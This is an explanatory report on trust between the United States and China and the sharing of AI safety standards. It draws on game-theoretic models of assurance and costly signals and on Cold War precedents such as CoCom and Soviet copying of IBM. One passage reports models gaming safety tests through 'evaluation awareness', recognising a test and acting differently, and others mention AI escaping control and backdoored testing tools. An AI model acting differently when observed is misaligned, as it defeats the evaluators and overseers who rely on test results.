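# Trust Between Rival States and the Sharing of AI Safety Standards

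## AI safety standards and trust between states: the basic terms

An AI safety standard is an agreed text on how to test, build or run an AI system so that it does not cause specified harms. The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI models, and in principle they could adopt the same safety standards. Both have some reason to, since a dangerous model released in one country can hurt people in the other. But each government distrusts the other's motives and, by extension, its tests.

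Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese one each announce that a new model has passed a test for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and officials in each country do not believe the other's result. Real announcements come close to this. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, the American company Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, examines that judgement. China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of recent models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a "red line", but for biology and chemistry the testers could not rule out that most models were in the "yellow zone" just below it.

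### What the two laboratories could share

The term "sharing standards" is used for several things that differ considerably in what they reveal and how easily a rival can believe them.

Definitions are the least revealing to share. Anthropic's threshold concerns what a model adds to a skilled and well-funded team. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes a different approach, which DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, published on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek's policy compares each unreleased model with existing models. A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker in the relevant field than the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight models, and an L3 model matches the frontier, the highest level of capability at the time. The L1 line therefore moves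 whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. A model could fall below Anthropic's threshold and still need special approval at DeepSeek, even if both companies report honestly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposes a common vocabulary. It sorts biological questions into three graded domains of risk as a step towards a standardised meaning of "high-risk" biology.

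Test methods are the next candidate, but a report that a model passed means little unless the tester specifies which version was tested. SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. The model refused throughout when the full production safeguards were on, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused even without the filters. The version tested matters more for open-weight models, because filters that run on a company's servers are not included in the download. DeepSeek's policy therefore requires tests without them, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

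Sharing test methods can also reveal secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a good test of dangerous capability uses techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own systems. A precise score for weapons-related skill also gives a target to anyone trying to build that skill. Writing the test questions may require classified knowledge.

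Test results reveal less, but a rival has little reason to trust them, and often none are published. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but Washington can't tell whether they did.

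States would use incident reports to tell each other when something has gone wrong, such as a model helping with an attack or escaping its controls. Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries first need a common definition of an "AI incident", and then rules on what information goes to whom and how serious an event must be to require a report. Existing databases draw on news articles, so they miss incidents the press doesn't cover.

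The remaining category is safety techniques, the engineering that makes a model behave better. Some techniques also make the model more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A state that shares such a technique may therefore be sharing capability too. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can more safely work together on written protocols than on tests or shared computing facilities, because a protocol mostly codifies what both sides already know. This supports starting with the text of a standard, but it does not help much with the two laboratories, whose governments doubt each other's results.

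### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Most of the standards that rivals already share are of another type, the compatibility standard, which is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. Advocates of common AI standards often use this type as their model. In *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, the entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani cites mobile roaming, saying that phones work abroad because the industry agreed on protocols and that everyone gained.

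The analogy is limited because a roaming protocol largely enforces itself and an AI safety standard does not. If a phone departs from the protocol, it fails to connect, its owner notices within minutes, and its maker loses sales. If a laboratory skips half of a biological safety test, the model it ships works as well as before, possibly better because it refuses fewer requests, so the customer sees nothing wrong. Any harm may come years later, to strangers, and investigators might never trace it back to the missing test.

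Even an honest laboratory can break a safety standard without knowing it, because AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would in use. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this "evaluation awareness" rose in Chinese models from almost none to near the American level within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

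Some standards are meant to provide both compatibility and security. An encryption standard, for example, lets two computers exchange messages and is also supposed to prevent third parties from reading them. Users can easily check that the exchange works by trying it, but the protection can fail for years with no outward sign.

### How a standard is made and how it gains force

International standards mostly begin with national bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit, while China's, the Standardization Administration, is a government agency. National members nominate experts, largely from industry, who draft the text in committees. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter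 of all votes cast oppose it, so neither the American nor the Chinese member can block a draft alone. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) follows much the same rules and runs a joint committee with ISO for information technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies take part in its technical work, but governments hold the formal votes and usually try to reach consensus.

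Countries also write standards for domestic use, and the drafters are often the organisations that must comply. A Chinese AI safety standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists among its drafters a state standards institute, the national computer emergency response team, several universities, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. American committees also rely on company engineers. Outsiders may reasonably wonder whose interests such standards serve, though few others seem to have the knowledge to write them.

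A standard is voluntary when the committee publishes it, but it gains force when a legislature or regulator writes it into law, or when a large buyer, often a government, makes it a condition of purchase. Trade law adds some pressure too, since the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on international standards, according to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*. Article 2.4 requires governments to base mandatory product rules on a relevant international standard where one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

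The agreement on technical barriers to trade is a weak tool for AI safety. It accepts national security as a legitimate aim of regulation. Its text, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers "all products", which in trade law means goods, and a model that people use over the internet looks more like a service. Government purchasing specifications fall under a separate agreement. Members also disagree on whose standards count. The parallel treaty on food safety and animal and plant health names its three standards bodies, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains, but the agreement on technical barriers names none. Bucknall and colleagues argue that Chinese actors have used this part of trade law to justify imposing ITU standards that favour Chinese interests on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is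 the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

### Conformity assessment and mutual recognition

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard, which publishing the standard does not show. Who carries it out matters a great deal. DeepSeek's approval committee draws its members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts when necessary. SecureBio is independent of OpenAI, but it could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release only because OpenAI gave it access about three weeks ahead.

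In a third arrangement, one state tests a rival's model without needing permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. Z.ai had published no safeguard results to compare. Beijing cannot easily check CAISI's finding because the biology questions are private. The questions also measure only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are correct.

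Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which each country accepts the other's test results or certificates. In the case of the two laboratories, the American government would accept a Chinese certificate in place of an American test, and the Chinese government would do the same for American certificates. This commits a government to much more than a shared standard does, since two countries can adopt an identical standard and still each insist on doing all the testing themselves. Article 6 of the trade agreement requires members to accept foreign results whenever possible, even from different procedures, but only if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance, so a government that doubts the foreign laboratory can refuse.

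### What a government has to trust

Trust between states here means a state's belief, strong enough to act on, that the other side would rather keep an agreement than exploit it. Accepting a foreign test result requires this trust in the other side's intentions, as well as confidence in its competence and in the standard or testing tool itself.

Doubts about intentions are the hardest for an engineer to answer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, grants that any capable AI system without adequate safeguards carries risks, but locates the most serious risks of Chinese AI in "the political system that builds, shapes, and deploys these systems". On that view, a better biology test would change little. The worry is sharper in biology because several states probably maintain active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, according to a US intelligence community assessment cited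 in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Chinese officials also see bad faith on the other side. When a British agency reportedly predicted in late 2026 that China would frequently use AI for hacking, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity and damaging mutual trust, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Still, a state can benefit from an agreement with a government it distrusts. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both the United States and China would gain from managing the biological risks of open-weight models together.

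Competence is a separate matter, because a well-meaning laboratory can run a poor test. Evidence can resolve this kind of doubt. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics. On its own private software test, however, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 above that level for coding. Competent testers may also test for different things. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute, found that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar approaches, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run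 its national test flawlessly without giving American officials any information about weapons risks.

The testing tool could also contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it spy on, disable or deceive a system. If American and Chinese engineers jointly wrote the software that runs the biology test, either team might hide a flaw that makes its own side's models appear to pass. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor", and suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Openness helps with the software, but publishing the biology questions would make them available to would-be weapon makers and to developers training their models to pass.

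### Verification, decoupling and blocs

Verification means checking another state's compliance without relying on its word. It is narrower than testing, which explores what a model can do, because it only confirms or refutes an existing claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. For the two laboratories, verification would mean showing that a specific model produced a specific score on a specific set of questions, ideally without either side handing over the model or the questions. Bucknall and colleagues discuss such audits, whose reported results others can confirm, as a promising subject for joint research. These checks would reduce the need to trust the other side's intentions, but both governments would still have to trust the checking tool.

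Governments can also respond to suspicion by decoupling, which means deliberately cutting technology trade, supply chains or joint work between countries. If enough countries take sides, they form blocs, which share suppliers, rules and tests and exclude those of a rival group. Separate national tests do not amount to a bloc, but they make one easier to form. The United States has CAISI's private benchmarks, and Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led safety benchmark by July 2026. If other countries each start accepting only one of the two, a laboratory's passing result on either will count only in some countries.

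Washington and Beijing's chances of avoiding that outcome depend partly on whether they must trust each other before they can share safety standards at all. They may need to, but writing and using common standards might itself build the trust, or good enough verification might let them do without much of it.

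## Must trust come first? Three answers and a worked model

Western security officials often expect rules, mechanisms and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more commonly regard trust as a precondition for cooperation, according to *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Several writers in the United States take a third position, that the US and Chinese governments can cooperate on AI safety without trusting each other, as long as each acts in its own interest or can check what the other does.

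### The case for each position

The argument for putting trust first starts with how distrustful governments judge proposals. Xiao argues that each weighs any joint project by whether it helps the rival, even if both fear the same danger. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily tell what a system is for or how risky it is. Chinese officials also suspect the motives behind safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

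Nicholas Wheeler, an international relations scholar, gives a different reason in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). A peaceful gesture from an enemy is ambiguous, and he argues that trust between the two leaders is the best assurance that each will read the other's signals correctly. One of his cases is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not trust each other at the outset, so the case also suggests that contact can build trust.

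Xiao thinks "strategic mutual trust" over AI is unrealistic at present, but that the two countries should still try limited technical cooperation, such as exchanging information about AI failures and accidents. The contrast between the two diplomatic cultures is a broad generalisation, and Xiao gives no examples of it. It may describe how some Chinese officials think and still not predict what Beijing will refuse.

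Xiao's account of the past decade gives mixed support to the view that trust grows out of rules and contact. Chinese and American researchers met at the same conferences for years, and those meetings led to early agreement on principles such as "meaningful human control". But relations worsened once Washington began to treat AI as a matter of national security. A defender of this view could answer that the conferences created no obligations, so neither government saw the other keep one. The sharing of nuclear safety methods between Cold War rivals may offer better precedents.

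Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, appeals to both countries' self-interest in Hass and Chan's written interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country, so both gain from making that harder, and this "does not require broad trust". Chan proposes non-binding guidelines with shared definitions of high-risk uses, so that attackers could not simply use models from whichever country restricts them less. The two governments would also exchange some information about attempted misuse and set up an emergency hotline.

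Sheehan (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials still meet to compare testing methods, and they gain confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, which Sheehan distinguishes from confidence in its intentions. He thinks sustained dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he accepts that the other side may still fail to act. As a rough rule for what to share, he suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

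The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the risk of losing control of an advanced model. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Beijing therefore has its own reasons to ask how American laboratories prevent such an accident.

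Self-interest, however, leads each country to take only the precautions it would take alone, and some precautions are attractive only if the rival takes them too. A laboratory that delays a release for three months of biological testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Sheehan concedes that parallel work might not be enough.

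MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) combine parts of all three positions in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also for Brookings. They want government experts to begin with regular exchanges on testing and ways to reduce risks, without bargaining or concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, but only after gradual confidence-building "restores a minimum level of trust". They disagree here with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to aim at agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander do not specify how much trust would be enough. Game theory can show what that amount depends on, though it can't determine the amount for a real negotiation.

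### Why two willing states may still fail

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard account of how states that want the same thing can fail to get it. It begins with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, the group traps a stag and everyone eats well, which is what each of them wants most. If one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest get nothing. Each will therefore stay only if he expects the others to stay. A hunter who says he distrusts his neighbours makes cooperation less likely, because he gives them a reason to expect him to leave.

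A government that is content today may not be content in ten years, and it cannot bind its successors. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. For example, Washington may restrict chip exports for its own protection, and Beijing may reasonably feel less secure as a result.

A state that is sure of its own good intentions can misread such a reaction. Jervis cites Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who told a Senate hearing in 1949 that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. American officials could draw the same conclusion from Chinese complaints about safety talks, and be wrong for the same reason. But Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to this kind of error that they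 made the opposite one, and mistook Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

Officials sometimes overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

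Jervis argues that the dilemma depends most on how much harm exploitation would do. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions a great deal, while a well-fed hunter can wait and see. Similarly, states that can survive being cheated find it easier to trust others.

### A worked model

Game theorists call a situation like the Stag Hunt an assurance game. Suppose the United States and China agree that their laboratories will run a full set of biological safety tests before releasing a frontier model. Each government then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or to defect by letting its laboratories skip the tests. The illustrative payoffs below are for one government, and the other faces the same ones.

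| This government's choice | The other complies | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complies | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Defects | T = 3 | P = 2 |

Both governments do best when both comply (R), because each is then safer from its own models and the other's. A government that defects while the other complies (T) gets faster releases but risks harm from an untested model at home. If both defect (P), both release faster but face the danger of untested models. A government does worst when it complies alone (S), because it bears the delay and remains exposed to its rival's untested models.

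Let p be the chance, in one government's judgement, that the other will comply. If it complies, its expected payoff is 4p. If it defects, it expects 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. Complying is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, and therefore when p is at least 2/3. The general rule is

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what a government loses by complying with a rival that defects, and R − T is what it gains by complying with a rival that complies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies and uses the term "minimum trust thresholds". If each government sees an even chance that the other will comply, both will skip the tests and get 2, although both would have preferred to comply and get 4. Once each expects the other to defect, neither can do better by complying alone.

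Now suppose each government would discover the other's cheating early enough to limit the damage, so that S rises from 0 to 1.5. The threshold falls to 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and the two governments with even expectations now comply, though neither trusts the other more than before. This is the best argument for checking as a substitute for trust, but some trust is still necessary, because a government that saw only a one in five chance of the other complying would still defect. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a state will not develop aggressive intentions later.

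The threshold falls to zero if complying alone is no worse than joint defection (S ≥ P). Sheehan's parallel approach fits this case because a government runs the tests that are worth running whatever its rival does. The approach is therefore most persuasive for precautions that impose little burden and mainly protect the country taking them.

The model also helps explain how Sheehan's technical dialogue could matter without changing either side's view of the other's intentions. A rival complies only if it means to and is able to. If American officials put the chance of good intentions at 90 percent and the chance of competent testing at 70 percent, p is the product of the two, 0.63, just below the original threshold of 2/3. A dialogue that raised their estimate of competence to 80 percent would bring p to 0.72, making compliance the better choice. But if they put the chance of good intentions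 at only 50 percent, p would stay below the threshold even if they were certain that Chinese testing was competent.

### When cheating pays best

In the calculation so far, a government facing a compliant rival prefers to comply too. If the two highest payoffs are swapped, so that joint compliance is worth 3 and cheating on a complier is worth 4, T exceeds R and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, even a government certain that its rival will comply then gets more by cheating, so no amount of confidence makes compliance the better choice.

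Repetition can help if each government stops complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a government that keeps complying gets 3 each time. With these numbers, a government does at least as well by complying if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. A penalty can also help. If a government is sure that the other will comply, a certain penalty of 1 removes the advantage of cheating, and so does a one-in-four chance of a penalty of 4. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the violation, and a skipped safety test is easy to hide.

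Researchers disagree about which of these games fits AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual case for racing assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the prospect of such an advantage would give rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of a system able to defeat any army, and whoever controlled it could overwhelm the winner's own democracy. They conclude that an informed and rational state would prefer joint restraint to a race, and would race only if it believed that others would. They call this a "trust dilemma", and it has the structure of the Stag Hunt.

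In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a stronger temptation to cheat. Two countries agree to pause frontier development, but each would do best by advancing secretly while the other waits. The pause can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This condition becomes harder to meet over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster and the other country would have less time to respond. In an illustrative example, cooperation remains workable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A race by both countries remains a stable outcome throughout.

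The two models differ partly because they deal with different agreements, but leaders' beliefs matter as well. A president who is confident that American companies could control superintelligence may think it is worth cheating for, however sound Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is. The temptation to cheat probably also varies between standards. It may be weak for biological safeguards, since a terrorist could use a cheating state's own model to attack it, and much stronger for a limit on training, where secret progress is itself valuable. Bessent's remark about pausing is consistent with either game, since he could have made it whether he would gladly pause if China did or wanted to race anyway.

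### Agreeing on which standard to use

A pure compatibility standard removes the temptation to cheat. Suppose two countries each get 4 if their phones use the same radio protocol and 0 if the protocols differ. Once both have adopted the same one, a country that leaves goes from 4 to 0, so neither has to trust the other to stay. They may still disagree about which protocol to adopt. If the American one is worth 4 to the United States and 3 to China, and the Chinese one is worth the reverse, each country prefers its own protocol but would accept the other's to avoid a mismatch.

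In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states in contests of this kind mostly disagreed over which point on the "Pareto frontier" to choose, meaning the set of outcomes at which one party can gain only if another loses. Their relative power decided the result. No state could settle the allocation of radio frequencies alone, so states created joint rules and revised them as power shifted. They created no joint rules for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was more lopsided and states did not agree on basic principles.

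Countries may disagree about whose definitions an AI safety standard should use, and they may also doubt that others will comply. Trust helps only with the second problem. China might refuse to adopt an American-drafted test because it fears cheating, or because it judges that the test favours American companies. Better verification would not change that judgement. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". He seemed to have the terms of cooperation in mind.

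### What a small first step can prove

Jervis suggested that rivals break a large deal into a series of small ones, so that each can see whether the other cooperates, and loses little if it doesn't. Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, worked out when such steps build trust. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he defines trust as a belief that the rival would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it, which is nearly the meaning used so far. In the model above, this means believing that the other side's R is higher than its T. This belief is not quite the same as p, because a rival with good intentions may still defect out of fear.

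Wheeler (2008) objects to Kydd's definition. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that a belief based on the other side's self-interest is not really trust. The distinction matters in practice because a rival that complies out of self-interest may stop when its interests change.

In an earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that states can reassure each other through "costly signals" if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A costly signal is an action that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. A friendly speech risks little, so an untrustworthy state can make one as readily as a trustworthy one.

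Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out Kydd's model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states deal with each other twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. Each knows its own preferences but not the other's. With the payoffs used earlier, for example, a trustworthy state gets 4 from joint compliance and 3 from cheating on a complier, and those numbers are reversed for a would-be cheater. Each state puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at one in three, which is too low for cooperation in a single round.

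Suppose each state takes compliance in the first round as proof of good intentions and defection as proof of bad ones. The table gives a state's expected total over both rounds.

| First-round stakes, relative to the second | Trustworthy state: complies first / defects first | Would-be cheater: complies first / defects first | Who complies first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth | 2.80 / 2.23 | 2.77 / 2.27 | Both |
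| Half | 3.33 / 3.17 | 3.17 / 3.33 | Only the trustworthy state |
| Equal | 4.00 / 4.33 | 3.67 / 4.67 | Neither |

When the first step is tiny, compliance doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. A cheater would also comply, because it gives up little and can exploit the other side's confidence in the second round. When the first step is as important as the second, even a trustworthy state is too afraid to take it. When the first step has half the stakes of the second, a state that meant to cheat would not comply, so compliance is good evidence of trustworthiness. Both states can then cooperate fully in the second round even though they began with little trust.

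However, with these payoffs and a starting trust of one in three, a first step separates the two kinds of state only if its stakes are between 0.4 and 0.67 times those of the second round. If trust starts at one in ten, the range shrinks to between about 0.11 and 0.12, which leaves negotiators almost no room for error. Kydd himself was optimistic, writing that states that want only security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

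Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They gave each player the payoffs of either a trustworthy state or a cheater, told them the odds that their partner was trustworthy, and paid them according to the results. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest.

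Starting trust mattered much more than the theory predicts, though. When players knew that their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This gives some support to the view that trust must come first, at least in the weaker form that reassurance is much harder without it. The percentages probably don't apply to governments, which have more time and advice than students playing for about a dollar a round, and far more to lose.

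Several early steps on AI are weak signals by Kydd's test. In 2024 Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each side favoured this for its own reasons, so a state that planned to cheat on other AI agreements could have said it too. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI models under control, and thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not publish. That may be a good reason to publish, but it also means Beijing would learn little about American intentions from it.

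A more informative step would give up something that a cheater would want to keep. A laboratory could show a rival government's testers a serious safety failure that it had kept private. In Kydd's model each state sees the other's first move perfectly, but in this example the testers could not easily tell whether the laboratory had shown them its worst failure or a minor one, so they would need some way to check even a well-chosen first step.

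## 1949 to 1991: Western export bans and separate Soviet-bloc technology

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep computers, machine tools and other goods with military uses from the Soviet Union, rather than build trust over advanced technology. They did so even while the two sides exchanged some nuclear safety methods. They coordinated their export bans through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and closed in 1994. The Soviet bloc meanwhile developed its own computers and chose a colour television system that most of Western Europe did not use, though distrust only partly explains this divide.

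### How CoCom worked

CoCom depended on trust among its members because it had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. At first, American aid held the committee together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid, and Washington had lost most of its leverage. The members stayed because they agreed on the need to keep military technology from the Soviet Union.

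The committee kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Only the industrial list caused much argument. Members agreed not to sell its most sensitive items without special permission. They could sell a second group of items in limited quantities, and a third in any quantity if they monitored how the buyer used the goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

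A firm that wanted to sell a banned item asked its government to request an exception. Every CoCom member had to agree, so a single government could veto a request, but the exporter's government could still invoke its national interest and allow the sale. A State Department official recalled about 12 such cases in 30 years. CoCom considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet American exporters made about half of all requests, mostly for computers, and in 1976 the committee rejected 36 requests, none of them American. Some allied officials and businessmen suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American companies, while others blamed the delays on its slow bureaucracy.

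The value of approved exceptions to the export bans rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, during the easing of tensions known as détente. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

### Evasion and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

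Members enforced the rules through their own laws, with varying enthusiasm. Of the 17 countries that eventually belonged, only the United States controlled the resale of goods by their first foreign buyer, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The Soviet Union also stole technology it could not buy. The KGB created a directorate for acquiring Western technology in 1963 and had about 1,000 agents on this work worldwide by the early 1980s, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

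The best-known violation of CoCom's rules began when Soviet buyers looked for machines that could cut large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, refused them at first but reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of those rules. Toshiba then supplied computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the controls. A shipyard in Leningrad used the equipment to make quieter propellers for submarines, and NATO found those submarines much harder to track. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. The French government defended its own firms' sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

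This resembles the Stag Hunt, with a company as the hunter who hears that another has already left his post. But Toshiba may have wanted the money all along and used the French sales as an excuse. Either way, the case suggests that friendly relations may not be enough to make a shared rule hold. CoCom's members were mostly military allies facing a common enemy, yet they could not reliably tell what one another's companies were selling.

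### Copying IBM's computers

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and many of their machines could not run one another's programs. The BESM-6, the most advanced, handled characters in six-bit units, while the Minsk machines used seven-bit units. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, later chief designer of the system that replaced these machines, describes the incompatibility in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

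Meanwhile, the American company IBM had announced System/360 in 1964, a family of small and large computers with a common architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on), so customers could move to a bigger model and keep their software. In 1966 Soviet planners ordered their own family of compatible computers. A commission led by the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture in January 1967, mainly so that the new machines could run software already written for IBM's. A Soviet institute had also found that programs for System/360 needed between a third and two-thirds as much memory as comparable programs on the BESM-6 or another Soviet model.

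Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland then joined the project, which became the Unified System, or ES EVM in its Russian initials. Despite the alliance, Hungary and Czechoslovakia each insisted on building an extra model that was incompatible with the main line.

Accounts of when Moscow decided to follow IBM differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American research organisation RAND, recalled that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, whereas the official history dated it to December 1969. Przhijalkovskiy's account suggests that officials made the decision more than once. In 1969 the deputy chief designer, B. I. Rameev, proposed switching to a design sold by the British company ICL and the German company Siemens. The Soviet Union already had access to examples of those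 machines, and both companies were ready to help. His opponents answered that IBM had more and better software, and that Soviet engineers could get it even though the embargo barred IBM from helping them. They won in December 1969, and Rameev left the project.

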